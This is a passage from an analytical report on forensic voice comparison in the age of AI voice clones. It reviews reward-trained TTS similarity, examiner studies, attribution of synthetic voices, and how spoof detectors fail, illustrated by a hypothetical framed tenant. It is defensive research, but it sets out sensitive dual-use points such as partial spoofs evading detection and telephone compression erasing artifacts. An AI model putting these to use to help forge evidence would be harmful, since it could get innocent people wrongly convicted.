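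Two other papers limit the reward for very high similarity. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stops increasing the reward once the cosine similarity reaches 0.85. *FlexiVoice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce speech in a given person's voice with any emotion the user requests. Its similarity reward is 1 if a speaker-verification program accepts the clone as the same person and 0 if it does not.

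| Developers | Similarity reward | Other rewards | Similarity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Cosine | None | 0.574 → 0.647 |
| Wang and colleagues | Cosine, weight 1 | Transcript accuracy, weight 1; sound quality, weight 0.4 | 0.770 → 0.818 (CosyVoice 3.0, English) |
| Li and colleagues (SwanVoice) | Cosine, weight 0.5 | Pronunciation, weight 0.5 | Not reported |
| Cai and colleagues | Cosine, capped at 0.85, weight 0.3 | Transcript accuracy, weight 0.7 | 0.639 → 0.643 |
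| Chen and colleagues | Pass or fail | Requested emotion | 99.2% → 91.0% accepted (English, neutral sample) |

The rows come from different networks and test sets, so only the changes within a row mean much, and even these vary widely. Cai and colleagues gained almost nothing from their similarity reward, and listeners rated the model about the same before and after training with it. They then added a reward from a program trained to compare each clone's rhythm, pitch and energy with a human recording of the same sentence. Similarity rose to 0.661, and listeners clearly preferred the result. Since the earlier rewards were still in use, the new one may not account for all of the improvement.

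FlexiVoice's acceptance rate fell even though acceptance was part of the reward. Chen and colleagues explain that a model has to change pitch and energy to turn a neutral or sad sample into happy speech, which lowers similarity. The share of clones with the requested emotion rose from 58.8% to 89.4% in the same test. The landlord's forger would face a similar trade-off, because the tenant's plumbing videos are presumably calm and the threat has to sound furious.

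The choice of reward also affects how useful excessive similarity is as a warning sign. An uncapped cosine reward keeps rising as the output gets closer to the sample, even past the point at which real recordings of one person usually score, while a pass-or-fail reward stops rising at the threshold. The cap of 0.85 probably made little difference, because the model's average was far below it.

### Clones that score above genuine recordings

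VoiceBox's clones scored about as high as genuine speech, and clones from some newer models score higher. DMOSpeech's clones averaged 0.69, while genuine recordings of the same people averaged 0.67. The researchers used 3,711 test sentences from LibriSpeech audiobooks, made each clone from a three-second sample, and used software to compare the clone with that sample. Listeners who judged 80 sentences also rated the clones as more similar to the sample voice, giving them 4.35 out of 5 and the genuine recordings 3.51. The researchers warn that this exposes a limitation of speaker verification and creates a risk of misuse.

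Wang and colleagues tested two models, CosyVoice 3.0 and F5-TTS, on a standard collection of 2,020 Chinese and 1,088 English sentences. They scored the clones with ERes2Net, the speaker-recognition network that had supplied the reward during training, and with a second speaker-recognition network, based on Microsoft's WavLM speech model, that had not.

| Clones | Genuine speech, ERes2Net | Clones before and after, ERes2Net | Genuine speech, WavLM | Clones before and after, WavLM |
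|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3.0, Chinese | 0.775 | 0.830 → 0.859 | 0.755 | 0.777 → 0.804 |
| CosyVoice 3.0, English | 0.742 | 0.770 → 0.818 | 0.734 | 0.701 → 0.743 |
| F5-TTS, Chinese | 0.775 | 0.796 → 0.827 | 0.755 | 0.760 → 0.777 |
| F5-TTS, English | 0.742 | 0.753 → 0.790 | 0.734 | 0.677 → 0.705 |

After training with the similarity reward, CosyVoice 3.0's clones scored above genuine speech in both Chinese and English, on both ERes2Net and WavLM. Its Chinese clones had already done so before that training. The result can depend on the network, since F5-TTS's English clones scored above genuine speech on ERes2Net but below it on WavLM, both before and after training.

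These tests favor the clone because they compare it with the sample whose voice, room and background noise it copied. A clone can therefore score higher than a genuine recording without being more like the person. An examiner would compare the landlord's voicemail with the police interview, which the forger has probably never heard, so the clone's advantage might shrink or disappear. Averages alone are also not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

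Published similarity scores depend heavily on details of the test. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, gives an example from a task in which a model is given the first three seconds of a recording and generates a continuation. The average similarity is 0.754 when researchers compare only the new speech with those three seconds. It rises to 0.905 when they keep the three genuine seconds at the start of the clone and compare it with the whole original recording. Both recordings then begin with the same genuine audio, which makes them more alike. The difference of 0.151 is about twice the improvement that Park and colleagues achieved by training.

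The same critique lists other inconsistencies. Some researchers compare the clone with the original sample, and others compare it with a version that their own system has compressed and reconstructed. Test sets drawn from the same LibriSpeech collection range from 40 recordings to 1,234, and one model's word error rate was 2.6% on the small set and 4.2% on the large one. Many papers also don't list the samples they used, so other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly.

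### Do the gains carry over to other networks?

An examiner will probably use a different speaker-recognition network from the one the developers trained against. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the gain in similarity usually carried over to WavLM, a network they had not used in training. CosyVoice 3.0's similarity rose about nine-tenths as much on WavLM as on ERes2Net in both English and Chinese. For F5-TTS, the proportion was about three-quarters in English, just over half in Chinese, and only about a third on a harder set of Chinese sentences with repeated words and tongue twisters. These proportions are rough because the same difference in score can mean more on one network than on another.

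The researchers trained CosyVoice 3.0 only on Chinese and English, but its WavLM scores also rose by 0.030 to 0.046 in each of seven other languages. In a separate test, ten native Chinese speakers and ten native English speakers compared clones made before and after training, and preferred the later ones for both voice similarity and overall quality.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the training did not overfit to the rewarded network. That seems right for CosyVoice 3.0, but the results for F5-TTS suggest that a substantial part of its gain was specific to ERes2Net. The study also tested only one other network, built for the same task of telling speakers apart. Because background noise can affect speaker embeddings, the sound-quality reward may have produced some of the gain on WavLM. Still, switching networks would be a weak defense against clones like these. These results don't show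 how a complete forensic system would respond to a clone sent through a telephone line.

Many developers measure similarity with the same network, or the same kind of network, that they trained against. Park and colleagues define the reward and the reported score by the same formula and name only one network, ECAPA-TDNN. Their 0.647 may include gains that would not appear if another network measured similarity. For DMOSpeech, the researchers trained the network used in the loss to imitate two existing networks, one of them from the same WavLM-based family as the network that produced the final scores. The listeners' ratings of DMOSpeech are better evidence because they did not depend on any network.

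Listeners can also notice changes that barely affect the similarity score. Without the speaker-verification loss, reducing the DMOSpeech model from 128 steps to four lowered its score only from 0.55 to 0.53, but listeners' ratings of voice similarity fell from 4.03 to 3.69. The DMOSpeech paper suggests that the four-step model made the voices more generic while preserving the broad features that the network measures.

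Chen and colleagues also used one network, CAM++, for both the reward and the evaluation, which in their case makes the result more convincing. Training against CAM++ should have inflated FlexiVoice's acceptance rate, so the fall from 99.2% to 91.0% is probably a real loss of similarity, and another network might have shown a larger drop.

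## What happens when synthetic speech enters a forensic comparison

Developers usually test a voice clone by using software to compare it with the sample it copied. A forensic examiner has other recordings of the person, listens to them as well as measuring them, and may notice something odd. Malinka and colleagues tested whether this is enough to catch a clone. Their study included two of the three examiners who routinely compared speakers for criminal cases in the Czech Republic at the time. Both judged whether individual sentences were genuine or synthetic, and one, Examiner A, also put 20 recordings through the steps of an ordinary case.

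### One examiner and 20 recordings

The researchers prepared five recordings for each of four Czech public figures. Every recording contained four sentences. One was genuine, two were full spoofs, in which a machine spoke all four sentences, and two were partial spoofs, in which one synthetic sentence replaced a genuine one. Half of the spoofs came from YourTTS, the open-source model from 2022, and half from the 2024 version of ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service. Both programs worked from about three minutes of the person's speech.

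Examiner A listened to each recording, measured its pitch where possible and ran the usual software. The software compared the recording's speaker embedding with that of a separate genuine recording of the same person and returned a likelihood ratio (LR). The examiner wrote a conclusion in free wording, as in a case report. The examiner had instructions to consider that some recordings might be partly or wholly synthetic, but did not know which ones. The researchers counted a recording as flagged if the conclusion mentioned synthesis even as a possibility.

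| Four recordings of each kind | LR | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| YourTTS, full spoof | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, full spoof | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| YourTTS, partial spoof | One at 215 | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, partial spoof | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

All four of the older program's full spoofs had LRs below 1, so the ordinary speaker comparison alone was evidence that the imitated person had not spoken. Three of the four ElevenLabs full spoofs had LRs within the range for genuine speech. Examiner A flagged the spoofs with LRs of 0.002 and 4.6 but missed those with LRs of 14.9 and 32.7. If the landlord's voicemail had been the spoof with an LR of 32.7, a court that started from even odds and didn't know about cloning would have concluded that there was a 97% probability that the tenant made the call.

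That clone's average pitch was about 114 hertz, compared with 88 hertz in the known recording of the genuine voice. But an examiner can easily attribute such a difference to the circumstances of the call, especially in a case like the landlord's, where the caller was almost shouting.

### Scoring clones as different speakers

Half of the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, comes from pairs of different speakers. Suppose we count the four ElevenLabs full spoofs as such pairs, since the person they imitate did not speak. Their average penalty is:

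¼ [log₂(33.7) + log₂(15.9) + log₂(5.6) + log₂(1.002)] = ¼ (5.07 + 3.99 + 2.49 + 0.003) ≈ 2.9

An uninformative system has an average penalty of 1, so a court that relied on these four LRs to decide whether the named person had spoken would have done worse than a court with no voice evidence. The same software did well on the four genuine recordings, none of which had a penalty above about 0.4, and on the YourTTS full spoofs, none of which had a penalty as high as 1.

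The figure of 2.9 is high because the LR, which compares this person only with other people, is being used to decide whether a person or a machine produced the speech. It does not prove that the software is badly calibrated. An LR of 32.7 may be right for a clone, since the program copied this person's voice. Recalibration could not fix the problem, because any adjustment that lowered the LRs of the three successful clones would also lower those of genuine recordings in the same range.

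Four recordings are also far too few for a stable average. One more clone as poor as the one at 0.002 would lower the average to 2.3.

### One false sentence among genuine ones

Suppose the tenant did leave the landlord a voicemail, but only to complain about his deposit, and someone inserted the sentence about burning down her house. Most of the recording would then be genuine, but the incriminating sentence would be synthetic.

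Malinka and colleagues' partial spoofs were built this way, and the software was of little use against them. All four from ElevenLabs had LRs within the genuine range, and Examiner A flagged only one. The software probably failed because it condenses a whole recording into one embedding, so three genuine sentences can outweigh a false one. This can hide even a poor imitation. One YourTTS partial spoof had an LR of 215, higher than any ElevenLabs recording, although no full YourTTS spoof reached 1. Examiner A flagged that partial spoof because of an artifact between 13 and 17 seconds into the recording.

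Kim and colleagues' audiobook scores, which averaged 0.66 for genuine pairs and 0.09 for different people, allow a rough estimate of the effect. If a recording's score were the average over its sentences, three genuine sentences and one from a stranger would score (3 × 0.66 + 0.09) / 4, or about 0.52. The bell curves fitted to the audiobook scores still give an LR of roughly 800 in favor of a single speaker at that score. Embeddings do not average this simply, and the tails of the curves are unreliable, but the overall result could easily still point to the tenant even with one sentence in the wrong voice.

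An examiner could compare each sentence separately. This would help against a stranger's voice or a bad clone, but short extracts carry less information, as Weber and colleagues' call-center validation showed. A good clone would also pass, as all four sentences did in three of the ElevenLabs full spoofs.

Examiner A noted a suspicious passage in five of the eight partial spoofs and flagged exactly those five. The examiner caught them by paying attention to particular moments, and the LR did not help.

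### Opposite errors from two examiners

In the listening task, the examiners wore headphones and had no software or known recordings. They labeled each sentence genuine or synthetic and rated their confidence. The table combines their answers for the sentences in all 20 Czech recordings.

| Czech sentences | Examiner A answered "synthetic" | Examiner B answered "synthetic" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 genuine | 1 | 25 |
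| 20 from YourTTS | 17 | 18 |
| 20 from ElevenLabs | 5 | 20 |

Examiner A failed to detect most of the ElevenLabs sentences. Examiner B called all of them synthetic, but also most of the genuine speech. In the landlord's case, Examiner A might have helped convict a framed tenant, and Examiner B might have helped acquit one who made the threat.

We can calculate a likelihood ratio for each verdict. Examiner A answered "genuine" for 39 of 40 genuine sentences and 15 of 20 from ElevenLabs, so that answer is only 1.3 times as probable for a genuine sentence as for an ElevenLabs one. Examiner B's "synthetic" is 1.6 times as probable for an ElevenLabs sentence as for a genuine one. Each examiner's other answer was much more informative, since Examiner A hardly ever called genuine speech synthetic and Examiner B never called an ElevenLabs sentence genuine. A court would need to know which way an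 examiner tends to err before it could interpret either verdict. These counts come from only four voices, so the ratios are very rough.

Both examiners seem to have known they were struggling. They gave low confidence ratings for 44 of their 46 errors and medium ratings for the other two. An examiner who could have declined to answer might have avoided most of these mistakes, but would then have had nothing to tell the court.

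The examiners also judged English recordings of nine public figures. They caught 94% of the sentences in YourTTS full spoofs and 65% of those from ElevenLabs, compared with 84% and 63% in Czech, so working in a second language can't be the main reason they found ElevenLabs harder. On the English recordings, their results were also compared with those of 82 ordinary listeners using the F1 score, which rewards catching synthetic sentences and penalizes false alarms. The examiners did much better on full spoofs from ElevenLabs (0.79 against 0.48) but worse on partial spoofs from YourTTS (0.68 against 0.90).

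Malinka and colleagues claim only that these failures can happen, and do not estimate how often. Only one examiner did the full casework, on four speakers, and the researchers did not inspect the software's calibration. The test was also easier than a real case in some ways. Examiner A had been told to consider synthesis, 16 of the 20 recordings contained synthetic speech, and none had gone through a telephone line. The clones date from 2024, and newer programs need far less than three minutes of speech. On the other hand, an examiner in a real case might have several known recordings instead of one.

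### Other software, other accents

*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (Univaso and San Segundo, 2025) tested FORENSIA, a program used by forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie. The test used 12 genuine and 12 cloned recordings of 12 English-speaking public figures, taken from an older collection of clips found online. FORENSIA's equal error rate was 6% when both recordings were genuine and 20% when one was a clone.

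The second figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not say which answer counted as correct when a clone was compared with a genuine recording of the person it imitated. If the correct answer was "same speaker", FORENSIA matched about 80% of the clones to that person. If it was "different speakers", FORENSIA matched only about 20%, which would be much better for the tenant. "Same speaker" seems more likely, because the paper also reports an equal error rate of 20% for pairs of clones, and two clones can share a speaker only in the sense that they imitate the same person. With 12 speakers, a single voice can shift either figure by several percentage points.

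In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, clinicians cloned patients' voices before operations that remove most of the tongue. On three speaker-recognition networks, the clones generally scored about as high against a patient's speech as the patient's own recordings did against one another. But one patient's clone scored 0.958 on a WavLM network and only 0.500 on ECAPA-TDNN, where the average was 0.806. Scores from different networks are not on the same scale, but an examiner could plausibly have found that clone convincing with one network and doubtful with the other.

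These studies provide little evidence about accents, although a program trained mostly on standard speech may flatten a regional one. *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, a 2026 conference abstract by Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes from the University of York, describes a project that could fill part of this gap. The team recorded 16 people, four each with southern standard British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong accents, and is using ElevenLabs to clone their voices. They want to learn which features of speech best separate a clone from the real speaker when the examiner has a genuine sample. The abstract reports no results.

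Their plan covers voice conversion as well as text-to-speech. In voice conversion, one person speaks and the program changes the voice, so a forger could shout the threat himself and keep his own timing and anger while sounding like the tenant. The team plans to convert each of the 16 speakers' voices into each of the others, for 240 combinations.

### How clones sound to other people

An examiner became involved only because the landlord thought the caller sounded like her tenant. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how often a clone would pass at this stage. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs and played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners, who did not know that any of the speech was synthetic. The listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical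 listener accepted every pair of genuine recordings from one speaker, but only 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

Another 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Yang and colleagues describe the two results as coming from the same listeners, but the groups were separate, so we can't tell from the study how often one person would recognize the tenant's voice and also notice that a machine was speaking. The results do suggest that warning the landlord about clones would have helped her only a little. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* adds that listeners leaned toward labeling clones as human.

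Tang and Groh's listeners were harder to convince, accepting only 59% of clones. The recordings may explain much of the difference. Tang and Groh mostly compared clips from different interviews. When both clips came from the same interview, their listeners accepted 91% of genuine pairs instead of 69%. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project, probably in the same room with the same microphone, so the clones could copy that background along with the voice. The landlord's task is closer to Tang and Groh's test, because she has to compare a telephone message with her memory of a man's ordinary speech.

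Listeners may also hear something that similarity scores miss. Tang and Groh fitted a line to show how often listeners answered "same" as cosine similarity rose for genuine recordings, then applied that line to clones and blends of two voices. With all 11 networks, the line predicted more "same" answers than listeners gave for synthetic pairs with high scores. The effect was modest for most networks built to tell speakers apart. The result is consistent with clones matching the features those networks measure more closely than they match the features people listen for. However, nearly all of the synthetic speech came from one commercial program.

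### Whose voice did the machine copy?

In some disputes, both sides agree that the speech is synthetic but disagree about whose voice it copies. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, reports on a lawsuit by Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese actor known for his deep voice. An anonymous TikTok account had used a similar voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. Its operator argued that the AI voice sounded like Tsuda's but was not his. The court nonetheless recognized a right to one's voice, for the first time in Japan, and said that using a voice with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal infringes that right. The account's name, "Nanami", was also a clue to the operator's intention, because it is the name of one of Tsuda's best-known characters.

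The operator's argument is not absurd in general. An AI voice might resemble an actor because someone cloned him, because someone cloned another person who sounds like him, or by chance. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, measured how often the last two happen. He collected recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, built a database of about 1,100 of them and searched it for the actor closest to each AI voice. He counted a match when the similarity reached a threshold set with genuine recordings. He used two speaker-recognition networks, one trained on Japanese voice actors and the other mainly on English speech.

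Kato generated 60 of the AI voices from 15 written descriptions, four voices for each. The program had no recording to copy, so these voices didn't imitate anyone.

| What was compared with the database | Network trained on voice actors | Network trained on English speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clones of actors in it: right actor reached the threshold | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| Clones of actors in it: a wrong actor ranked first and reached it | 1.5% | 19.0% |
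| Clones of people not in it: some actor reached it | 13.6% | 54.4% |
| Genuine speech of those people: some actor reached it | 17.5% | 48.9% |
| Voices designed from text: some actor reached it | 11.7% | 16.7% |

The clones in the table come from Seed-VC, a voice-conversion program. Genuine recordings of people outside the database produced false matches about as often as clones of those people did, so synthesis does not seem to be the cause. With 1,100 trained voices to choose from, each covering a wide range of characters, one will often be close. The same search effect misled the FBI in the Mayfield case.

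A chance match is hard to recognize from its score. On the English network, the designed voices that matched an actor typically scored higher than the median pair of genuine recordings of the same person. On the other network, they scored lower than most genuine pairs but still within the usual range.

Suppose an agency receives complaints about 1,000 clones of actors in the database and 1,000 designed voices. With the better network, about 818 of the clones would match the right actor and about 117 of the designed voices would match some actor, so roughly 87% of these matches would be real. If only one in ten of the AI voices were clones, that share would fall to about 44%. A match is stronger evidence when the actor was named before anyone compared the voices, because a chance match with one particular actor is much rarer than a chance match with any of 1,100. But most disputes start when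 some of the thousands of people who hear a voice notice that it resembles an actor, who then goes to a lawyer.

The designed voices may have matched actors for reasons other than chance. The program's developers have not disclosed its training data, so it may have learned from some of these actors. Kato considers this unlikely to explain most of the matches, because no designed voice matched an actor on both networks, and both should recognize an actor whose voice the program had reproduced. His argument is reasonable, and it suggests requiring agreement between networks as a safeguard. However, zero false matches out of 60 voices is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the sample is too small to show how well this would work. The rule would also reject some real clones.

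Raising the threshold has a similar drawback. On the English network, a threshold that cut wrong-actor matches from 19.0% to 0.3% also cut correct matches from 68.2% to 14.2%. At a comparably strict setting, the network trained on voice actors still recognized 57.1% of the clones and made no wrong-actor matches.

Nearly a fifth of the clones fell below the original threshold even on the better network, although other clones have scored above genuine speech. This is partly because Kato based the threshold on genuine pairs that could share a source recording, which made them unusually alike. When he used pairs from different recordings instead, the share of clones that matched the right actor rose by about one to eight percentage points, but the share of wrong matches also rose, by one to five.

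Fans are not a dependable check on the software. Kato cites an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a performer who appears online as an animated character. The viewers heard that performer and a different person, both using acting voices, and 56% said the two voices belonged to the same person. This shows that listeners who know a voice can be wrong, but an experiment with only one performer can't show how often they usually are.

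In *声音鉴定专家：想证明AI语音源自某演员，仅凭声学分析难下结论* (2026), an interview in the *Beijing News* (新京报), a Beijing forensic center says that acoustic analysis alone can hardly establish that an AI voice came from a particular actor's recordings. The examiner normally needs other evidence, such as the source of the training data, the model's parameters and the developer's records. The center lists identifying the exact source of a synthetic voice among the problems that current methods cannot solve at all.

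The center advises some clients not to pay for an examination. These include an actor who wants proof that a program learned from his voice but has only the audio, people whose disputed recording lasts only a few seconds, and people whose case depends on something other than the voice. The center earns its fees from examinations, which makes this advice more credible. Its explanation of ordinary voice comparison is less reassuring, because it still describes a person's voice as unique, like a fingerprint.

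A lawsuit can sometimes uncover the records the center says it needs. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge has allowed the radio presenter David Greene to proceed with his claims over a voice in Google's NotebookLM. The judge rejected Google's objection that the complaint was legally insufficient, but did not decide whether Google copied him. As the case continues, Greene can ask for documents showing whose recordings were used to make the voice.

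## Testing for synthetic origin as a separate question

The man Tsuda sued admitted that his videos used an AI voice, but in the landlord's case only the caller knows whether a machine produced the threat. An ordinary speaker comparison does not test for synthetic origin, so Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories test for it separately and report the two results side by side.

### Two pairs of propositions

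The speaker comparison assesses whether the tenant or another man spoke the words. A synthetic-origin test assesses whether a person spoke them or a machine generated them. Most programs for this second test, called detectors, do not assess whose voice it is. A finding of "human" therefore does not help the court choose between the tenant and another man with the same accent.

A single merged figure would also hide why a result was low. If the voice doesn't match the tenant's, the police should look for another caller. If it matches but the recording shows signs of synthesis, they should look for someone who had the tenant's videos and a motive to frame him.

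The origin proposition needs careful wording because neural networks also process genuine speech, for example in some audio compression and noise reduction. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) warn in *ASVspoof 5*, a report on the latest in a series of public competitions for detectors, that such processing can leave traces similar to those of synthetic speech. A detector might find these traces in a voicemail that the tenant really left. The court needs to know whether a person spoke the words, not whether a neural network processed the recording afterwards.

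### Combining the results

Engineers who build voice log-ins already combine tests of identity and origin. In spoofing-aware speaker verification, a system should accept a recording only if it is genuine speech from the right person. Many of these systems add a speaker score to a spoofing-detector score. If both scores are logarithms of likelihood ratios (LRs), this is the same as multiplying the ratios.

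Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification* why multiplying the two results can go wrong. Multiplication is correct for independent evidence about the same two propositions, but here the propositions differ. Suppose the speaker comparison gives an LR of 260,000 for the tenant against another man, and the detector's result is 100 times as probable from a clone as from a human. Multiplying 260,000 by 1/100 gives an LR of 2,600 for the tenant, which is still high because the comparison is so strong against strangers. But a clone is now the more serious alternative. With a clone share of 1%, the formula for three explanations gives 1 / (0.99 / 260,000 + 0.01 / 0.01), or about 1.

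Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues derive the same formula. They also give an example of a recording with a 30% probability of being the right person, 65% of being someone else and 5% of being a spoof. The additive rule accepts this recording because 0.30² is greater than 0.65 × 0.05, even though there is a 70% chance that the right person did not speak.

A court could update its probabilities in steps. In the earlier example, a similarity score of 0.65 left the tenant at 98.8% and a clone at 1.2%, with the other man practically ruled out. If a detector then gave a result 20 times as probable from a machine as from a human, the tenant's probability would fall to 80% and the clone's would rise to 20%. If the result were 20 times as probable from a human, the tenant's probability would rise to 99.9%.

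These steps are valid only if the detector adds new information. A clone may copy the background noise of its sample, which can raise the similarity score and also affect the detector. Multiplying separate LRs for the two scores would then count the noise twice. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues avoid this by fitting a bell curve to pairs of scores for each of the three explanations, including the correlation between the scores. An examiner without enough clones to do that could use the similarity score only to test whether the speaker is another man, and the detector only to test whether the recording is a clone. This discards only a little evidence, because the similarity score is almost no help in detecting a good clone.

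Double counting can also enter through a detector's training data. The ASVspoof 5 training set has 163,560 synthetic recordings and 18,797 genuine ones, a ratio of 8.7 to 1. If a detector trained on that mixture reports a 95% probability of synthesis, the odds are 19 to 1. Dividing by the training ratio leaves an LR of only about 2.2, even if the detector is perfectly calibrated. A court that took the 95% as evidence and then applied its own estimate of the share of clones would count the frequency of clones twice. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, remove the training proportions before they calculate an LR. Their system also keeps separate outputs for "another person" and "spoof", so a user can see why it rejected a recording.

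### How developers train and test detectors

A detector is usually a neural network that learns from recordings labeled genuine or synthetic and then scores new ones. Developers add noise, echo and compression to the training recordings so that the detector will still work on new recordings with the same distortions. The strongest detectors start from a large speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, which has learned the general structure of speech from huge collections of recordings. Many entries in the ASVspoof competitions average the scores of several networks.

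The first ASVspoof challenge took place in 2015. Fifty-three teams submitted systems to the fifth, which used audiobook readings that almost 2,000 volunteers recorded with their own microphones. The speakers and cloning methods in the final test did not appear in the training data. Seven of the 16 methods in that test included adversarial changes, small alterations meant to defeat a detector, a speaker-recognition system or both. The organizers also compressed some test recordings or processed them to simulate a telephone call.

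One track tested detectors alone. The other tested spoofing-aware verification on three kinds of trial: genuine speech from the target, genuine speech from another person, and a spoof. Its measure, called a-DCF, combines the three error rates:

a-DCF = 1.58 × (share of targets rejected) + 0.16 × (share of other people accepted) + 0.84 × (share of spoofs accepted)

A system that rejects 5% of targets and accepts 2% of other people and 10% of spoofs scores 0.079 + 0.003 + 0.084, or about 0.17. A system that accepts every recording scores 1. One that makes no mistakes with human speech but accepts every spoof scores 0.84, so excellent speaker comparison alone lowers the score only a little.

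The weights assume that about 94% of recordings come from the target, 1% come from other people and 5% are spoofs, and that a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection. These assumptions might suit a bank, but a criminal court has no reason to think that 94% of disputed recordings are genuine speech from the suspect, and accepting a clone could send an innocent tenant to prison. An examiner who reports LRs can leave the court to decide the prior odds and how serious each kind of error is.

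The best a-DCF was 0.28 when teams could train only on the challenge's data and one extra collection for speaker recognition. With large pretrained models, it was 0.07, and the next four systems scored between 0.11 and 0.14. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold that worked best on the test data. A threshold chosen beforehand can do much worse. In the track for detectors alone, the entry with the best discrimination gave scores between 0 and 1 that were not usable as log-LRs. At many thresholds, including the official one, it effectively accepted or rejected everything.

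Wang, Delgado and colleagues largely corrected that entry's calibration with a simple conversion of its scores. Another entry was calibrated from the start and had a Cllr of 0.2. *Calibrating neural networks for synthetic speech detection* (2024) describes a procedure for turning detectors' raw outputs into likelihood ratios. A laboratory with suitable data can therefore often fix poor calibration easily.

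Results since then have varied by dataset. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech and clones, Tan and colleagues cut the a-DCF from 0.24 to 0.13 with one type of network, but on ASVspoof 5 the same approach scored 0.60, slightly worse than the existing method's 0.59. In *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles*, Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached an equal error rate of 0.16% for spoof detection on data like their training data, but they report that unfamiliar collections, including ASVspoof 5, remained a critical problem.

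### Failures on unfamiliar recordings

After the ASVspoof 5 challenge, four of the five leading teams with pretrained models tested their detectors on other collections. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 synthetic recordings.

| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
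| ASVspoof 2021 (two sets) | 10.6% to 25.6% |
| Public figures, from the internet | 6.9% to 14.7% |

All four detectors did worse on the 2015 and 2019 collections than on ASVspoof 5, which includes much newer cloning programs, so older fakes are not always easier to detect. One detector had an equal error rate of 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 and 26.6% on the 2019 set. At those rates, a verdict of "synthetic" has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 22 on ASVspoof 5 and 2.8 on the 2019 set. A laboratory that applied the ASVspoof 5 figure to recordings like those in the 2019 set would overstate the strength of the evidence about eightfold.

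More training data did not reliably solve the problem. Wang, Delgado and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof collections and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. Its average error rate was 11.7% whether it was trained on the newest collection alone or on all three. The best combination lowered the rate to 11.0%.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) attributes this to what it calls coverage debt. Recordings vary in device, room, compression, speaking style, language, accent and cloning program, and the possible combinations multiply. Five devices, ten rooms, eight kinds of compression, five speaking styles and 20 accents make 40,000 combinations. Thirty cloning programs raise the total to 1.2 million, and each new program adds 40,000 more. Developers can collect recordings for only a small fraction of these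 combinations, and a forger can look for ones they missed.

Existing test results for three detectors, nine collections of genuine speech and more than 160 sets of fakes released between 2019 and 2024 show that a detector can go out of date. The strongest detector's errors were fairly low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for those from 2022, and much higher for those from 2024. Its errors were highest for meetings, interviews and social media, and lowest for people reading aloud. The differences between years may reflect other differences between the collections. The detectors were not retrained on the 2024 fakes, so the results do not show how well an updated one would do.

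*Harder or Different?* (2024) examined whether detectors fail because new fakes contain fewer clues or because they contain different ones. On one of the 2021 ASVspoof sets, the loss of accuracy came almost entirely from different clues. A laboratory can train a detector to find those clues if it can obtain samples from the program that made the fakes, but this doesn't help much when nobody has identified the program.

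*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), which compares new models with 25 existing detectors on unfamiliar data, suggests that many of the existing detectors rely on faint high-frequency traces that noise or compression easily destroys. Few of those traces would remain in the landlord's voicemail for such a detector to use if the call came over a traditional telephone line.

Univaso and San Segundo tested a much simpler detector that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the shape of the sound spectrum. Among recordings from the same collection as its training data, 98% of those it labeled as clones were clones. Among 24 recordings from another collection, half of them cloned, that share fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

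They also tried a commercial detector, HIVE, on clones of one Argentine man made with three programs. When a clone spoke different words from the sample it copied, as the landlord's caller presumably did, HIVE gave an average probability of 86% that it was fake. When it spoke the same words, the average was 61%. HIVE missed a clone when the researchers added loud background chatter, and also had trouble when they amplified the clone until it distorted. Someone almost shouting into a telephone could easily cause such distortion. HIVE classified the genuine recordings correctly throughout, but there were only four, and the noise and distortion tests used a single clone.

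Detectors can also label genuine recordings as fake. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls this a fundamental difficulty that affects every detector. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, cite research that found more false alarms for certain accents, age groups and genders, and particularly for people with speech impairments. If the tenant had a genuine recording that supported his alibi, a false alarm could discredit it.

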